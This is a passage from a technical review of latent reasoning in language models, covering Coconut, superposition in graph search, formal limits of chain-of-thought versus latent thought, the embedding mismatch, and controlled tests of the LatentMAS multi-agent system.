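| Pythia-160M | 80 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The two Llama models recovered far fewer tokens when the text was random words, but the number of bits recovered hardly changed, so the limit seems to be on information rather than length. For Llama-3.2-1B, about 6% of the 32,768 bits in each input vector were readable.

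That is still about 125 times the 17 bits in one Llama token. A weaker version of the bandwidth argument therefore holds, because a pretrained model can take in much more through one input vector than it normally receives. The experiment doesn't show whether the model's own final states carry information in a form it can use, because Kuratov and colleagues found each vector by a separate search, with the target text already known.

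High capacity also doesn't mean the contents are useful. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming*, but let the model generate freely instead of correcting it after each token. On Llama-3.1-8B, vectors that had scored 99.96% with the correction averaged 40% without it, because one early mistake ruins everything after it. Adding the target text one token at a time fixed this, and the new vectors reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens perfectly.

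Tarasov and colleagues then placed these vectors in front of ordinary test questions. Multiple-choice accuracy fell, even when the original text was also in the prompt, and the model almost lost the ability to generate answers. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards one string of tokens and does not encode the text's content in a form the model can use for anything else. A reusable latent would have to encode the content in such a form.

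A further objection applies however large the readable capacity is. The final state is a deterministic function of the text before it, so for any quantity Y,

I(Y; h_t | x_1, …, x_t) = 0,

where I is the information that h_t adds about Y for someone who already knows the text. The same holds for a whole chain of thoughts. All six of Coconut's thoughts are functions of the question, so they can't contain information about the answer that the question lacks. Once the question is 37 × 24, the answer is already 888.

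A thought can pass on a result the model has already computed. A model that receives 740 at its first layer doesn't have to spend its lower layers computing it again. This benefit has little to do with the vector's capacity to hold thousands of bits, because 740 takes only about 10 bits and a written token could deliver it equally well. The vector has an advantage over a token only when the next step needs several results at once, or a result that no token expresses.

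### Premise 3: the vector is the state of the reasoning

In the ordinary sense, the state of a process is whatever determines its next step. If a continuous thought were the whole state, z_(i+1) would depend only on z_i. Zhu and colleagues write the update in their survey as

z_(t+1) = Transform(z_t, S_t),

where S_t is stored history. In a standard transformer, S_t is the key-value cache. So even in this general description of latent reasoning, the state is a pair, and the vector is only one half of it.

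The latest thought, which is the final hidden state fed back as input, is much smaller than the key-value cache. GPT-2 with 12 layers and a width of 768 caches 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers for each position. After a 50-token question and six thoughts, the cache holds about a million numbers, compared with 768 in the latest thought. Most of the cached numbers belong to the question's tokens, but the thoughts have their own entries too, and every later position can read them.

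This makes it hard to tell why accuracy improves. If a model answers better after six thoughts than after none, the fed-back vectors might have carried the intermediate results. Or the model might have used each latent position to attend to the question and compute something, then read the result from the cache. In that case, an input with no content could work nearly as well.

However, the cache can't hold what the last layer adds, so that information can reach the lower layers only through the fed-back vector. The best case for the premise is therefore a narrower claim, that the vector might hold the part of the state that changes from step to step while the cache holds the problem.

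### A thought that lists every node reached

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, constructed a model that works in exactly this way. Their task is graph reachability, in which the model has to decide which of two candidate nodes it can reach from a starting node by following the one-way links listed in the prompt. Zhu, Hao and colleagues chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand and proved that each of its continuous thoughts is

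z_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v,

where V_c is the set of nodes within c links of the start, |V_c| is the number of nodes in it, u_v is the input embedding of node v, and the sum runs over all nodes in V_c. They call this a superposition. The embeddings are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so one can check whether a node is in the sum by taking the dot product of z_c with its embedding.

Take a graph with five nodes and the links A→B, A→C, C→D and E→B. The question is whether A leads to D or to E. In the first layer, the marker that follows each link copies that link's source and target into separate parts of its own vector. The search itself takes place in the second layer, in three operations:

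1. The current thought attends to every link whose source it contains.
2. Attention adds the targets of those links to the thought.
3. The feed-forward part sets every node above a small threshold to 1 and every other node to 0, and normalization rescales the result to length 1.

The table shows how the weight on each node's embedding changes. Zeros after attention represent small amounts of noise, because softmax attention gives every position some weight.

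| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (z_0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 1 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 |
| First thought (z_1) | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 0.577 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Second thought (z_2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The start contains only A, so attention selects A→B and A→C, which adds B and C to form the first thought. In the next step, attention also selects C→D, which adds D. It never selects E→B because E is never in the thought. D's weight of 0.192 is above the 0.05 threshold for a five-node graph, so D is kept, and rescaling then gives it the same weight as A, B and C.

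To answer, the model adds the two candidates to the last thought. That thought already contained D but not E, so D ends up with a weight of 2/3 and E with 1/3, and the model chooses D.

The main theorem is that one fixed set of weights solves every such problem, up to a maximum number of nodes, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the graph's diameter. The diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. For written reasoning with a fixed number of layers, the best known result needs on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of nodes. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a written procedure that needs this many steps. It processes reached nodes one at a time, each time writing a token for every node in the graph to record whether the search has visited it or still has to.

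This comparison is weaker than it looks. Nobody had proved that written reasoning needs n² steps, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues list a lower bound as future work. A written solution can also be short if the model picks the right branch each time. In a typical ProsQA graph of 23 nodes, n² is 529, but the shortest correct chain has about four links. The construction avoids having to choose between branches before there is evidence for which one is right.

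The thought meets all four tests, with one qualification about sufficiency. The first layer can read each thought, the thought is specific to the graph and the start, and the answer depends on it. The thought doesn't contain the graph's links, which the model looks up in the cached prompt at every step. But it contains all the progress so far, because no thought in the construction attends to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier thoughts from the cache wouldn't change the answer.

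This kind of vector suits search unusually well, because it is useful to keep several nodes under consideration. It suits arithmetic less well, since a mixture of 740 and 750 isn't much help to a model that has to add 148. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* develops this into a general trade-off, in which a model that commits firmly to one option calculates precisely but explores badly, while one that stays uncertain explores well but accumulates errors. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why Coconut did much better on ProsQA than on GSM8k. The ProsQA result is weak evidence for that explanation, because the training curriculum worked almost as well there without any latent thoughts.

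### How training can produce such sums

Choosing weights by hand doesn't show that training would find them. Coconut's curriculum seems unlikely to lead to them, because each training example contains only one path. A model that learns to predict the next node on that path might be expected to favor a single branch.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse why it might not. They study a simplified second layer, with no feed-forward part and no softmax in its attention, and assume that the first layer has already learned to copy each link's source and target. One number, μ, then controls the search. It measures how strongly a thought attends to links whose source it contains. If the current thought gives node v a weight of λ_v, the next one gives it

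β_v = λ_v + μ Σ λ_u,

where the sum runs over all nodes u in the thought that link to v. Whenever μ is positive, every node within one more link gets some weight, and no other node gets any. So a single positive number is enough for the search to spread. The remaining danger is that μ becomes so large that nodes with many incoming links drown out the rest.

Under Coconut's loss, μ changes during training at a rate proportional to

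d* − F(μ).

Here d* is the number of links from already reached nodes into the next node on the training path, and F(μ) is the average number of such links into each node, weighted by the model's current probabilities. As μ grows, the model gives more probability to nodes with more incoming links, so F(μ) rises. If some other node has more links than the one on the path, F(μ) eventually reaches d* and μ stops growing, with the model still giving comparable weight to several branches. If the node on the path has the most links, or ties for the most, μ grows without limit.

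The five-node graph falls under that exception because none of its nodes has more than one link from the nodes already reached. The growth does no harm here because B and C have the same number of links and so get equal weights for any μ. The bound matters in graphs where the branches differ.

*Emergence of Superposition* also covers a loss that rewards the model for predicting any reachable node, and under that loss μ always grows without limit. Even so, a bounded μ is probably one way to get superposition rather than a requirement for it. *Reasoning by Superposition* reports that a model trained on a closely related target, randomly chosen nodes from the edge of the search, had near-perfect accuracy and searched in much the same way.

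To test the theory, Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer from scratch on problems from ProsQA. They used the model's preference for links at the edge of the search as a stand-in for μ. This preference rose for about 125 epochs and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. Training on the first two thoughts was enough for the same preference to appear in the third and fourth. The finished model scored 96.2%. Pretrained language models may not learn anything similar, since *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch.

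### What written and latent reasoning can each compute

A single favourable example, such as graph search, can mislead. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the two kinds of reasoning on whole classes of problems. They represent a calculation as a graph in which each node is an operation and each link passes a result to a later operation. The graph's size is the number of nodes, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must be done in order. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

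Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can carry out such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to its size, while latent reasoning can do it in a number proportional to its depth. Written reasoning produces one result per token, but a continuous state can hold the results of all the operations at the same depth. However, the latent model in the proof needs more parameters, by a factor of the graph's size, because it must be able to perform those operations in parallel.

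These results show what is achievable, but they don't rule out that written reasoning could do better. To address that, Xu and Sato use circuit complexity. The class TC^k contains the problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve with a depth of about (log n)^k, where n is now the length of the input. They prove that latent reasoning with about (log n)^k steps can solve exactly the problems in TC^k, while written reasoning with the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). If TC^k contains problems that TC^(k−1) doesn't, as the theorem assumes, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful at that number of steps.

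Written reasoning also has a provable advantage, because sampling tokens lets a model make random choices as it reasons. It can then imitate algorithms that estimate a quantity by random trials, such as the number of true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, which can take far too long to count exactly. Continuous thoughts are deterministic, so a latent model can't make random choices until it writes its output.

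Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximate the answers to some counting problems as closely as desired, with high probability and in a reasonable number of steps, while latent reasoning can't guarantee this. They extend the result to random sampling from a set of solutions. Both proofs assume that randomized methods can approximate some quantities of this kind that deterministic methods can't. Latent reasoning is limited here because it is deterministic, which also weakened the bandwidth argument, since deterministic thoughts add no information. The theorem doesn't cover methods that add random noise to the thoughts.

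The paper's experiments support the claim about depth, but only for looped transformers, which feed the final states at *all* positions back into the model at every iteration. Xu and Sato used these because they found Coconut harder to train. The task was to decide whether one node in a 32-node graph could reach another. The looped model scored 95.8% with four iterations and 99.0% with six, while written reasoning scored 81.0% with eight steps, 88.2% with 32 and 100% with 64. A looped transformer can carry much more information between iterations than a single fed-back vector can, so its success doesn't show that one vector would be enough.

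### Where the proofs place a thought

All of these constructions prove that suitable weights exist, and the authors could choose weights that make each thought readable. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, the last layer outputs a sum of the same vectors that serve as input embeddings, which the first layer can already read. The proof therefore assumes no mismatch between final states and input embeddings. *Emergence of Superposition* similarly assumes tied weights.

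Requiring all embeddings to be perpendicular also demands a very wide model. A vector space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, and the construction reserves three separate blocks of dimensions for node information, so the model's width must be at least three times its vocabulary size. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the version Hao and colleagues used has a width of 768. Zhu, Hao and colleagues reply that practical models can fit many nearly perpendicular directions into fewer dimensions, which may be enough when a thought contains only a handful of nodes.

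In a tied model such as GPT-2, the construction could conceivably work. A final state that gives high scores to B, C and D points partly along their rows in the output matrix, which are also their input embeddings. In the untied OLMo-1B model that Lopardo and colleagues examined, a token's input and output rows were almost perpendicular. Without further training, a final state that strongly favoured B, C and D in that model would bear almost no resemblance to their input embeddings.

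## How final-layer states differ from input embeddings

The proofs about superposition assume that a final hidden state already resembles the vectors the first layer reads, but in trained models it usually doesn't. Papers on latent reasoning tend to describe the problem in a single phrase. *SkillMem* (2026) refers to different activation distributions, and *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to hidden states outside the token-embedding manifold, meaning the region that the embeddings occupy. These phrases cover three separate differences:

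- Scale: final states are usually much longer vectors than input embeddings, and the numbers in them vary more.
- Direction: the two sets of vectors point into different parts of the space.
- Meaning: an input embedding specifies which token is at this position, while a final state specifies which token is likely to come next, given all the text so far.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose an untied model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of only two tokens, A and B.

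| Token | Input embedding | Output row |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |

After the final normalization, the model's state is h = (0, 3). The logit for A is 0×0 + 3×2 = 6, and the logit for B is 0×2 + 3×0 = 0. The softmax therefore gives A a probability of e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 0.998. In ordinary generation, the model would choose A, and its next input would be A's embedding, (1, 0). If h is fed back unchanged, the next input is (0, 3), which is three times the embedding of B, even though the model gave B a probability of only 0.002.

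Correcting the scale alone doesn't help. Dividing h by 3 gives (0, 1), which is an ordinary input for the wrong token. Swapping the two coordinates corrects the direction but gives (3, 0), which is still too long. Doing both gives (1, 0), the embedding of A.

The difference in meaning appears when the model is less certain. The state (2, 3) gives logits of 6 and 4, so A has a probability of 0.88. Swapping the coordinates and rescaling to length 1 gives about (0.83, 0.55), which lies between the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first layer received only those two embeddings during pretraining, so it never had to learn to handle an input that means "probably A, possibly B", though it might still handle one sensibly.

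### Scale

In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared the lengths of final-state and input-embedding vectors in Qwen3-1.7B, which they were training to recommend products. The final states had an average length of about 45 and the input embeddings about 3, a ratio they reported as roughly 14. In *Think Silently, Think Fast*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the numbers in most pretrained models' embeddings centre on zero. The squared length of such a vector is about the number of coordinates times their variance. If the final states also centred on zero, a 14-fold difference in length would mean about a 200-fold difference in variance.

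The gap would be far larger without the final normalization. In the same model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports average lengths of 1,627 to 1,665 for states before that step. RMSNorm computes

Norm(r) = g ⊙ r / rms(r), where rms(r) = ‖r‖/√d.

Here g is the vector of learned gains and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Qwen3-1.7B has a width of 2,048, so if the gains are close to 1, the normalized vector has a length of about √2,048, or 45. This agrees with Su and colleagues' measurement. The stream is about 550 times as long as an input embedding before normalization and about 14 times as long after it.

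Normalization therefore keeps the states fed back at each step similar in length, however long the residual stream becomes. Without it, the next pass would start with a stream of length 1,650 and add to that. But the normalized length depends on the model's width and normalization gains, and nothing in pretraining makes it match the length of an input embedding.

The gap is larger in Monet-7B, a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reasons about images by feeding back its normalized final states. *Fill the GAP* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that these states were about 290 times as long as text-token embeddings but only 4.7 times as long as image embeddings. The final normalization shrinks the states, then lengthens them again by multiplying each coordinate by a gain. The gain vector has a length of 240.7 over 3,584 coordinates, so a typical gain is about 4. If final states have similar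 lengths at text and image positions, the model's image inputs must be about 60 times as long as its text inputs. The model can read both because it was trained on both, so there is no single correct input length.

An input's length matters even though the first layer normalizes a copy of the input before reading it, because the residual stream keeps the original length. If the first layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to the stream, it turns an ordinary embedding of length 3 by 45 degrees, but a final state of length 45 by less than 4 degrees. Later layers also normalize the stream and so depend on its direction, so an overlong input can greatly reduce the effect of the early layers' computations on later ones.

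Normalization also removes the raw stream's magnitude from the fed-back state, since doubling every number in the stream leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged. That magnitude may be informative. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B and found final-layer states with unusually large magnitudes at words such as "if", "therefore" and "check", near the points where the reasoning changed direction.

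An input vector can also be too short. Averaging c uncorrelated embeddings divides their length by about √c. Tan and colleagues train a model to read several tokens merged into one vector, and they divide the sum of the embeddings by √c instead of c to preserve the usual scale. Weighted mixtures of embeddings, which researchers often use in place of raw final states, also shrink this way.

### Direction

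Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of final-layer states and input embeddings in *Latent Reasoning in LLMs as a Vocabulary-Space Superposition*. (This is not the Deng who developed iCoT.) They made the comparison to justify training a model to reason in mixtures of token embeddings, as their method, Latent-SFT, does. They collected final states from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8k and plotted them with the token embeddings along their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The two sets had substantially different distributions, both overall and for individual tokens. The results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems.

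Deng and colleagues also report large differences in the means and variances, and they calculated two distances between the distributions. The Fréchet distance, FID, compares the sets' means μ and covariances Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD², uses a similarity function k to compare pairs of vectors within each set with pairs that take one vector from each:

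MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Neither distance separates direction from scale. If the final states were the input embeddings multiplied by 14, and both sets were centred on zero, every direction would match, but the Fréchet distance would still be (14 − 1)² = 169 times the total variance of the embeddings. Scale also affects principal component plots. If one set of vectors is much longer than the other, it largely determines the components, and the shorter set shrinks towards a point.

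Cosine similarity ignores length, and Deng and colleagues estimated it from random samples. It also needs a baseline, because the embeddings of two unrelated tokens may have a similarity close to zero. *Representational Capacity* found this in one group of models, most of them fairly wide. In such a model, a final state nearly perpendicular to a random embedding is no more unusual than any other token's embedding. In a second group, nearly all with tied input and output embeddings, the average similarity between embeddings was typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Those embeddings share a common direction, so a final state that lacked it would be unusual.

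Deng and colleagues then looked at how much of the available space the embeddings use. The singular values of an embedding matrix measure how far its rows spread along each of d perpendicular directions. In the models they examined, these values fell quickly, so the effective rank was well below the width. A common definition of effective rank converts the singular values into proportions p_i and calculates

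exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

The effective rank is 2 for two directions with equal proportions, but 1.38 for proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. Image inputs are similarly concentrated. Miao and colleagues found that 629 of 3,584 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the image embeddings they used for training.

From this, Deng and colleagues conclude that a latent thought should stay within the space of the embeddings. They define a latent thought as a sum Σ α_i e_i, where e_i is the embedding of token i and α_i is any real number. Taken literally, this definition excludes almost nothing. The vocabulary is many times larger than the width, so the embeddings almost certainly span the whole space, and any vector is then a sum of this form. In the two-token example, h = (0, 3) is three times the embedding of B. A low effective rank doesn't change this, because even a small spread in a direction is enough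 for the embeddings to span it.

Latent-SFT restricts its thoughts by taking the weights from a softmax. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the thoughts lie in the convex hull of the embeddings. In the two-token model, this hull is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the raw state h lies 2 units away from it. Weighting the embeddings by the token probabilities computed from h gives about (0.998, 0.002), which is almost exactly the embedding of A.

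### Why tied weights do not close the gap

Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, expect this mismatch to be worst in untied models, which learn the input and output matrices separately. But Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B are both tied, so tying prevented neither the separation that Deng and colleagues plotted nor the 14-fold gap in length.

Tying does prevent the worst failure in the two-token example, where a state that predicts A points exactly along B. In a tied model the logit for A is

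h · e_A = ‖h‖ ‖e_A‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the state and A's embedding. To predict A confidently, h usually has to lean towards e_A. It doesn't have to lean far. With the lengths from Qwen3-1.7B, ‖h‖‖e_A‖ is about 45 × 3 = 135. A cosine of 0.2, which is an angle of 78 degrees, then gives a logit of 27. If the other 150,000 or so tokens all have logits near zero, the probability of A is above 0.9999. Yet only 4% of the state's squared length lies along A's embedding. The other 96% can point anywhere that doesn't raise the competing logits too much.

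Lopardo and colleagues used another method, the tuned lens, to measure how far a network's input states are from its final ones. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a linear map plus a constant shift that makes the layer's hidden state predict the model's final output as well as possible. At the input of a tied OLMo-1B, this prediction differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits, compared with 7.0 in the untied version. The two versions were trained on different releases of the same dataset, so tying may not explain the whole difference, but sharing the matrix clearly hadn't made the model's inputs resemble its final states.

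Sharing the matrix also affects the lengths of the input embeddings. Early in OLMo-1B's training, after 20 billion tokens, the untied model's input embeddings all had lengths of roughly 0.8 to 1.0. In the tied model, length rose with token frequency, then fell for the most common tokens, much as it did in the untied model's output matrix. There is no reason to expect a fed-back state to follow this pattern. Consistent with this, *LatentLens* (2026) reports that aligned input and output embeddings weren't enough to make latent inputs helpful in an actual feedback system using the tied Qwen3-4B.

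### Meaning

The word "is" has the same input embedding after "The capital of France" and after "The capital of Japan", but its final states have to differ, because one predicts "Paris" and the other "Tokyo". The model should predict the same number after "37 × 20 =" and after "370 + 370 =", so ordinary generation would supply the same embedding next in both cases. The two final states could still be quite different, because each can contain traces of the calculation that led to it.

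Coconut puts each final state where the predicted token's embedding would have gone, but the two represent different things. The embedding of "740" represents 740 as a token already in the text, whereas the final state represents a prediction that 740 comes next, with some weight on the alternatives. The final state also contains context that the early layers would normally collect through attention, in the form the last layers produce for the output matrix.

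Neither rescaling nor rotation removes this difference, and people who use continuous thoughts don't want to remove it completely, because they hope to keep the extra information about the context and the unchosen alternatives. Making every state match the embedding of its most likely token would remove the mismatch, but it would be the same as going back to choosing tokens.

### From distance to harm

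Deng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch is harmful because the model's earliest parameters have only processed embeddings. They give the example of RMSNorm, which removes the overall length of its input but applies a separate learned gain to each coordinate. Suppose embeddings usually have small values in one coordinate, and training has produced a gain of 10 there to amplify them. If a final state had a large value in that coordinate, the same gain would make it dominate the output, and the first attention block would receive an input it wasn't trained to use. Deng and colleagues give this as one reason methods such as Coconut perform poorly.

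The explanation is plausible, especially for models that never trained with the loop, but a measured distance doesn't establish it. Models can use inputs that are unlike any token embedding, such as the vectors from which Kuratov and colleagues recovered long passages. Training can also adapt the early layers to new inputs, as seems to have happened in CODI, where GPT-2 learned to use raw states almost as well as transformed ones. Distance can also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when training collapsed, Coconut's thoughts moved away from the centre of the vocabulary embeddings and also became nearly identical to each other. That similarity could explain the failure just as well.

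Miao and colleagues tested whether the excess length of Monet-7B's thoughts harms its answers. While the model was answering questions, they rescaled each thought to the average length of the image embeddings without changing its direction. Accuracy rose from 70.75% to 71.63% on HRBench4K, a test of perception in high-resolution images, and from 61.3% to 63.3% on MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning about images. The excess length probably did some harm, but not much. Monet had trained with its overlong thoughts, and correcting a nearly fivefold error in their length raised accuracy by only about 1.4 points on average.

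Su and colleagues found that training diverged within the first epoch when they fed raw final states back as inputs and also required every intermediate state to predict the first part of a code for the recommended product. Training was stable when they instead turned each state into a weighted mixture of 64 learned vectors, initialized from token embeddings. They argue that rescaling alone would have left the direction wrong, but their fix changes both scale and direction, so the comparison can't show which one caused the divergence. They also attribute the failure to combining raw feedback with the prediction requirement. Coconut, which has no such requirement, can train on raw states.

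Deng and colleagues found the largest effect when they trained Latent-SFT with raw final states instead of its mixtures of embeddings. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 41.1% for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8k, and from 79.8% to 67.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a harder problem set. This replacement changes the input's scale, direction and meaning all at once, and also changes what the model has to learn. A mixture is defined by probabilities over the vocabulary, which the model already learned to predict in pretraining. A raw state is an unconstrained list of numbers, which Deng and colleagues say makes it a harder target. The lost accuracy could come from that difficulty as much as from early layers being unable to use the input.

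## Feeding states back into a model that was not trained for it

Coconut and CODI adjust a model's weights until it can use its own final states, so their results don't show whether the states were usable before that training. A more direct test is to run the loop on a model that was not trained for it. If pretraining alone had made the residual stream a reusable medium for reasoning, the model should do better when it reads its own final states than when it doesn't. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu et al., 2026) reports such an improvement with a system called LatentMAS. Other groups have since tested LatentMAS with stricter controls and found much less favourable results.

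### How LatentMAS works

LatentMAS runs several copies of one unmodified model, called agents, and gives each a different role through its prompt. In the sequential version, the agents are a planner, a critic, a refiner and one that writes the answer. The planner reads the question and its instructions, then takes latent steps instead of writing a plan. It passes its whole key-value cache to the critic, which places those keys and values in front of its own at every layer and continues in the same way. Only the last agent produces text. In a hierarchical version, specialists in mathematics, science and code pass their caches to an agent that summarizes them.

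The cache includes entries for the planner's prompt as well as its latent steps, so a later agent can read the question and the earlier instructions even if the latent steps are useless.

Zou and colleagues call this transfer lossless and prove that an agent gives the same output whether it reads the earlier agents' cache or recomputes everything from their inputs. This follows from how the cache works, but it doesn't show that the latent steps contain anything worth passing on. In another theorem, they assume that each of the state's 4,096 dimensions corresponds to a separate feature that can be positive, negative or absent, and conclude that it would take about 377 tokens of text to match one latent step in Qwen3-8B. Like the earlier bandwidth arguments, this measures only how much a vector could hold.

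### The realignment matrix

Because final states differ from input embeddings, Zou and colleagues multiply each state by a matrix, W_a, before feeding it back. They calculate W_a once from the model's existing weights. It should turn each token's row of the output matrix into the same token's input embedding:

W_out W_a ≈ W_in.

The best fit in squared error is the pseudoinverse of W_out times W_in. For numerical stability, they use regularized least squares:

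W_a = (W_outᵀ W_out + λI)⁻¹ W_outᵀ W_in,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. (Their version also divides by a constant, which the next step cancels.) The system then rescales the result to α, the average length of an input embedding:

next input = α h_t W_a / ‖h_t W_a‖.

In the earlier two-token model, each output row is the token's embedding with its coordinates swapped and doubled. W_a therefore swaps the coordinates back and halves them. The state h = (0, 3), which predicts A, becomes (1.5, 0). The embeddings have length 1, so rescaling to that length gives (1, 0), the embedding of A.

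The fit is perfect there because the model has as many dimensions as tokens. Suppose it also had a token C, with the output row (−2, 0) and the input embedding (−1, 0). C's output row is the opposite of B's, which is (2, 0). A matrix sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, but the embeddings of B and C, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), aren't opposites, so no matrix can send both rows to their embeddings. The least-squares solution still sends A's row to (1, 0), but it sends B's to (0.5, 0.5) and C's to (−0.5, −0.5).

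Real models have far more tokens than dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, W_a has about 17 million entries but must satisfy about 600 million equations, one for each number in W_in. An exact solution exists only if W_in is a linear transformation of W_out, as it is in a tied model.

*LatentLens* measures how far the fit falls short, using the relative error

‖W_out W_a − W_in‖ / ‖W_in‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In two tied models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the error is less than one in a million. W_a is then almost the identity matrix, so realignment does little more than rescale the state. In untied models the error is 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and 0.938 for Llama-3.1-8B. A W_a made entirely of zeros would have an error of 1.

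Zou and colleagues also support W_a with a theorem about the Wasserstein distance between realigned states and token embeddings, which measures how far one set of vectors would have to move to become the other. They prove that, before rescaling, this distance is at most ‖W_out W_a − W_in‖, apart from the constant omitted above. W_a minimizes this bound, but with an error of 0.919 and about 150,000 tokens, the bound is still roughly 350 times the length of a typical embedding. After rescaling, realigned states and embeddings have similar lengths, so the distance between them could hardly be more than twice that length anyway.

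In a tied model the limit is close to zero, which would mean that rescaled final states have the same distribution as embeddings. The measurements of tied models in the previous section make that hard to believe. The theorem's weak point is its assumption that every final state is a mixture of output rows, and that the same mixture of input embeddings is a normal input. Real final states also carry context that no such mixture captures.

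### The reported gains

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS with three sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. The sequential version was on average 14.6% more accurate than a single agent and 2.8% more accurate than agents that exchanged text. For the hierarchical version, the gains were 13.3% and 4.6%. The two versions used 70.8% and 83.7% fewer tokens than their text-based counterparts and ran about four times as fast. W_a raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3% on three tasks. Qwen3-14B did best with 40 to 80 latent steps per agent.

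LatentMAS saves time even if the fed-back states carry nothing useful, because 40 latent steps run far faster than generating thousands of tokens. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because LatentMAS differs from a single agent in its prompts and cached context as well as its latent steps, and any of these could raise accuracy.

The single-agent baseline also looks low. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 53.0% alone and 75.3% in LatentMAS. In the *LatentLens* experiments, the same model scored 75.3% alone. Those experiments allowed 8,192 tokens per answer, while Zou and colleagues allowed 4,096, so some of their single agent's answers may have been cut off.

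In Zou and colleagues' plots, W_a moves the final states into the region that token embeddings occupy. They also found that latent thoughts were less similar to one another than the vectors from text-based agents, with an average cosine similarity of 0.093 against 0.142 on Qwen3-8B. They interpret this as greater diversity and expressive capacity, but random vectors of that width would have an average similarity close to zero, so low similarity is no evidence that the thoughts contain useful information.

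### The same prompts without latent inputs

The central control in *LatentLens* keeps all the agents and their prompts but removes the latent steps. Later agents can still read the earlier prompts from the cache. If the latent steps contribute anything, LatentMAS should beat this control. The experiments covered seven benchmarks, with 20 latent steps for each agent except the last. Mean accuracies, in percent, were:

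| Condition | Qwen3-4B (tied) | Qwen3-8B (untied) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| All agents' prompts, no latent steps | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| LatentMAS | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Agents exchanging text | 80.6 | 83.0 |

The extra prompts helped both models by two to three points. Adding latent steps then lowered the score by 6.2 points on the smaller model and 17.4 on the larger. Qwen3-14B, which is also untied, lost 27.4 points. On some tasks, latent steps could have seemed to help if LatentMAS had been compared only with a single agent. On GSM8K, for example, LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B scored 90.1% and a single agent scored 87.8%, but using the prompts without latent steps gave 90.7%.

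Two programming benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, account for about two thirds of the loss on Qwen3-4B and four fifths of it on Qwen3-8B. On MBPP+, Qwen3-8B fell from 74.3% to 26.5%. The number of answers from which the test software couldn't extract valid code rose from 35 to 207 out of 378, while the number of programs that ran but failed rose only from 62 to 71. The latent steps seem to have disrupted the form of the answer more than the reasoning behind it. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K did not fall.

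The main comparisons used one random seed, although the losses were statistically significant on four of the seven benchmarks for both models.

### Zeros and noise in place of thoughts

To find out what causes the damage, *LatentLens* kept the latent positions but changed the vectors fed to the model there. One condition left out W_a and only rescaled the final state. Others used zeros, random noise of matching length, or the model's own vectors with their coordinates shuffled.

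| Input at each latent position | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, realigned with W_a | 72.9 | 64.2 |
| Final state, rescaled only | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| Zeros | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| Noise, fed in directly | 43.2 | 81.4 |
| Noise, passed through W_a | 42.4 | 76.5 |
| Realigned state, shuffled | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| *No latent positions* | *79.2* | *81.6* |

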